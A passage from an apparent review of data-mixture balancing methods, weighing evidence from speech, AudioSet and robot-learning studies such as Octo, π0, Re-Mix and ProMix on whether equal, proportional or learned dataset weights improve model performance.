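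Dang and Ngo call the Tamil result the most striking evidence for balancing, but Tamil already had 25.1% of the utterances before balancing. Balancing changed the mix of Tamil recordings but left the language's share almost unchanged. Malay's share rose almost sixfold, yet its error rate fell by 37%, compared with 78% for Tamil. Tamil had more room to improve, so this doesn't show that balancing failed, but it does suggest that most of the Tamil gain came from fine-tuning on 216 hours of Tamil.

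English and Mandarin also improved with equal shares, though they might have improved more with larger ones. Fine-tuning a second model for just as long on the same recordings, but with proportional sampling, would settle both points.

### A test of balancing on sound classes

*Weakly Labelled AudioSet Tagging with Attention Neural Networks* (2019) tests balancing directly, though across classes within one dataset rather than across several pooled datasets. AudioSet is a collection of sound clips in 527 classes, with far more speech and music than rarer sounds such as bagpipes. The paper compares three ways of training the same model, using a score that gives every class equal weight. Training on all the clips without balancing scored 0.268. Training only on a balanced subset of 22,160 clips raised the score slightly, to 0.274, while training on all the clips with balanced batches raised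 it much more, to 0.317.

However, *Dataset balancing can hurt model performance* (Moore, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) found that balancing improved results on AudioSet's public test data but worsened them on an unpublished set collected under the same conditions. It also found no evidence that balancing helped rare classes more than common ones, although helping rare classes is the usual reason for balancing. A gain on a single test set is therefore weak evidence for balancing, even when the comparison is otherwise fair.

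### Robot mixtures set by hand

Robot datasets usually pair camera images with the movements of a robot carrying out a task, often under human control. A model learns to predict the movements. Open X-Embodiment pools more than 60 such datasets from many laboratories, with over 2 million recordings in total.

The developers of Octo, an open model for controlling different robots, picked 25 of these datasets (*Octo*, 2024). They first weighted them by size, then doubled the weight of the datasets they judged more diverse and reduced the weight of a few repetitive ones that would otherwise have dominated. A small Octo model trained on this mixture succeeded in 83% of 40 trials, compared with 60% for an earlier mixture of 11 datasets and 43% for a single dataset. This comparison supports using more datasets but doesn't test the weights. The developers call for a more thorough analysis of mixture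 quality.

Later models have used other rules. *π0* (2024) describes a model trained on 903 million time steps of its developers' own robot data, plus open datasets that make up 9.1% of the mixture. The developers weighted each combination of task and robot by n^0.43, where n is its number of samples, because hard tasks such as folding laundry were over-represented. A combination with 100 times as many samples as another therefore gets about 7 times the weight. π0 clearly beat OpenVLA and Octo, but the developers had trained all three models on the same mixture, so the comparison doesn't test the choice of exponent.

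As with the size caps in instruction tuning, a successful model shows that its mixture was good enough to be a useful starting point for other developers, but not that the rule used to set it helped. Agreement between teams is also weak evidence, because they often borrow each other's mixture weights. *villa-X* (2025), for instance, bases its Open X-Embodiment mixture mainly on earlier ones. Ten models that inherit the same mixture therefore reflect roughly one choice, which may never have been tested.

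### Re-Mix

Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, did test the weights. Their method adapts DoReMi to robot data. Before training, they rescale the movements in each dataset to the same average and spread, then sort them into bins, so the model predicts a category instead of an exact number. Because robot datasets are small, they use the latest saved version of the reference model that has not started to overfit any of them.

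The rescaling matters because robots move in different ranges and units, which makes their losses hard to compare. The researchers showed this by mixing real demonstrations with a dataset of random movements, which no model can learn to predict. The random dataset got 94% of the weight with a cruder form of rescaling, but only 16% with theirs.

They then learned weights for 11 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, with about 350,000 demonstrations. The table shows six of them. (The paper calls proportional sampling "uniform".)

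| Dataset | Proportional | Hand-chosen | Re-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 40.9% | 26.8% | 42.5% |
| Kuka | 24.9% | 25.1% | 12.1% |
| Bridge | 22.7% | 27.5% | 19.9% |
| Toto | 3.4% | 4.1% | 16.3% |
| UR5 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Cable Routing | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.2% |

Hejna and colleagues tested the mixtures by training a new model on each, with a few demonstrations from their own two robots added at a 5% share. The test tasks involved objects, positions or movements missing from those demonstrations. They reported that Re-Mix outperformed proportional sampling by 38% on average, and the weights experts had chosen by hand for an earlier model by 32%.

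The gap was also large when the weights were used to decide which data to discard. With a quarter of the data left, the success rates over four tasks were 82.5% for Re-Mix, 52.5% for the hand-chosen weights and 37.5% for proportional sampling. Each task had only 10 trials, so these are 33, 21 and 15 successes out of 40. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but the test was narrow because it covered only four tasks.

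Re-Mix performed best while giving RT-1, the largest dataset, slightly more than its proportional share and cutting Cable Routing, one of the smallest, by half. The experts cut RT-1 and raised most of the small datasets, but gained only 6% over proportional sampling. Re-Mix cut Kuka the most, which a robot had collected on its own and which may contain poorer movements. In a simulated task with data from six human operators, Re-Mix raised the combined share of the two best operators from 23% to 43%. So the benefit seems to come at least partly from data quality, which a cap on dataset size doesn't account for.

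Some of Re-Mix's success may also be luck. It gave the Toto dataset nearly five times its proportional share, possibly because Toto's movements follow an unusual pattern that is hard to fit. Toto happens to contain pouring motions similar to flipping a bowl, one of the test tasks on which Re-Mix did especially well. Hejna and colleagues note that favouring datasets with unusual movements is not necessarily desirable.

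The weights also mattered less when the data was more uniform. When the researchers divided the Bridge dataset into 32 scenes and trained on all of it, Re-Mix and proportional sampling did about equally well. They suggest that the model could fit every scene anyway. Re-Mix did better only when they discarded three quarters of the data.

### Equal shares against proportional ones

*ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) provides the clearest robot test of simple balancing because it directly compares proportional and equal shares. It uses about 9,500 recordings from Open X-Embodiment in seven groups, which range in size from 368 recordings of stacking cups to 4,786 of wiping tables. All the models in the table have the same design and 50 million trainable parameters.

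| Shares | Average success | Success on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 64.1% | 47.2% |
| Equal | 68.4% | 51.4% |
| Hand-chosen | 70.3% | 54.6% |
| Re-Mix | 74.8% | 65.4% |
| ProMix | 76.2% | 68.5% |

Equal sampling scored 4.3 points higher than proportional sampling, well outside the margin of error. The average counts every group once, which favours equal sampling. But all five groups with published scores improved, by 3 to 5 points, so the gain did not come simply from trading performance on large groups for performance on small ones. For the overall averages to be right, the other two groups, which include table wiping, must have gained about 6 points on average. Cutting table wiping from half the mixture to a seventh therefore probably did little harm. The imbalance was only 13 to 1, though, so equal sampling did not have to repeat a tiny dataset thousands of times.

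Learned weights added another 6 to 8 points. ProMix resembles Re-Mix but finds the weights with a model of only 15 million trainable parameters, and adds a reward for keeping them even. The two methods' results differ by no more than the margin of error, so the main advantage of ProMix is that it needs less compute. When Sima and colleagues removed the reward for evenness, the weights became concentrated on a few groups and success on the worst group fell to 48.7%, below the result for equal shares.

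Learned weights do not always outperform a fixed ratio. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) describes fine-tuning Octo on original demonstrations and relabelled pieces of them. In one version, a fixed ratio of 1 to 2 gave 89% success on single instructions, compared with 73% for the weights learned by Re-Mix. Re-Mix did better at completing two instructions in a row, with 36% success compared with 30%. With only two sources to balance, trying a few ratios by hand may be enough.

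### When more robots make things worse

Balancing also does not remove the differences between robots. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, pooled datasets of a few hundred thousand to hundreds of millions of frames. To stop the largest from dominating, they skipped frames. For example, they used every seventh frame of one large dataset and every frame of most small ones. Skipping frames loses little information, since neighbouring frames are often nearly identical. They did not compare this sampling with training on the unbalanced pool.

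They did test what happened as they added more kinds of data. After pretraining, they fine-tuned each model on 24 simulated kitchen tasks:

| Pretraining data | Success |
|---|---|
| No robot pretraining | 45.1% |
| Open X-Embodiment datasets | 54.7% |
| Plus other real robots | 48.8% |
| Plus simulated robots | 49.6% |
| Plus robots controlled by joint angles | 50.0% |

Adding data from other real robots removed more than half of the benefit of pretraining, and adding further data recovered little of the loss. Pretraining on Open X-Embodiment alone also gave the best average on a second set of simulated tasks. The researchers attribute the loss to interference between dissimilar robots.

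Part of the cause could be that the added datasets displaced Open X-Embodiment data. The training schedule they describe draws about 61 million examples, while the full balanced pool has about 180 million frames. If every run had the same length, each added dataset reduced the training time spent on Open X-Embodiment. Foroutan's team separated the effect of adding English from the effect of displacing other text by adding English to a fixed amount of other text, and the same design would work for robots.
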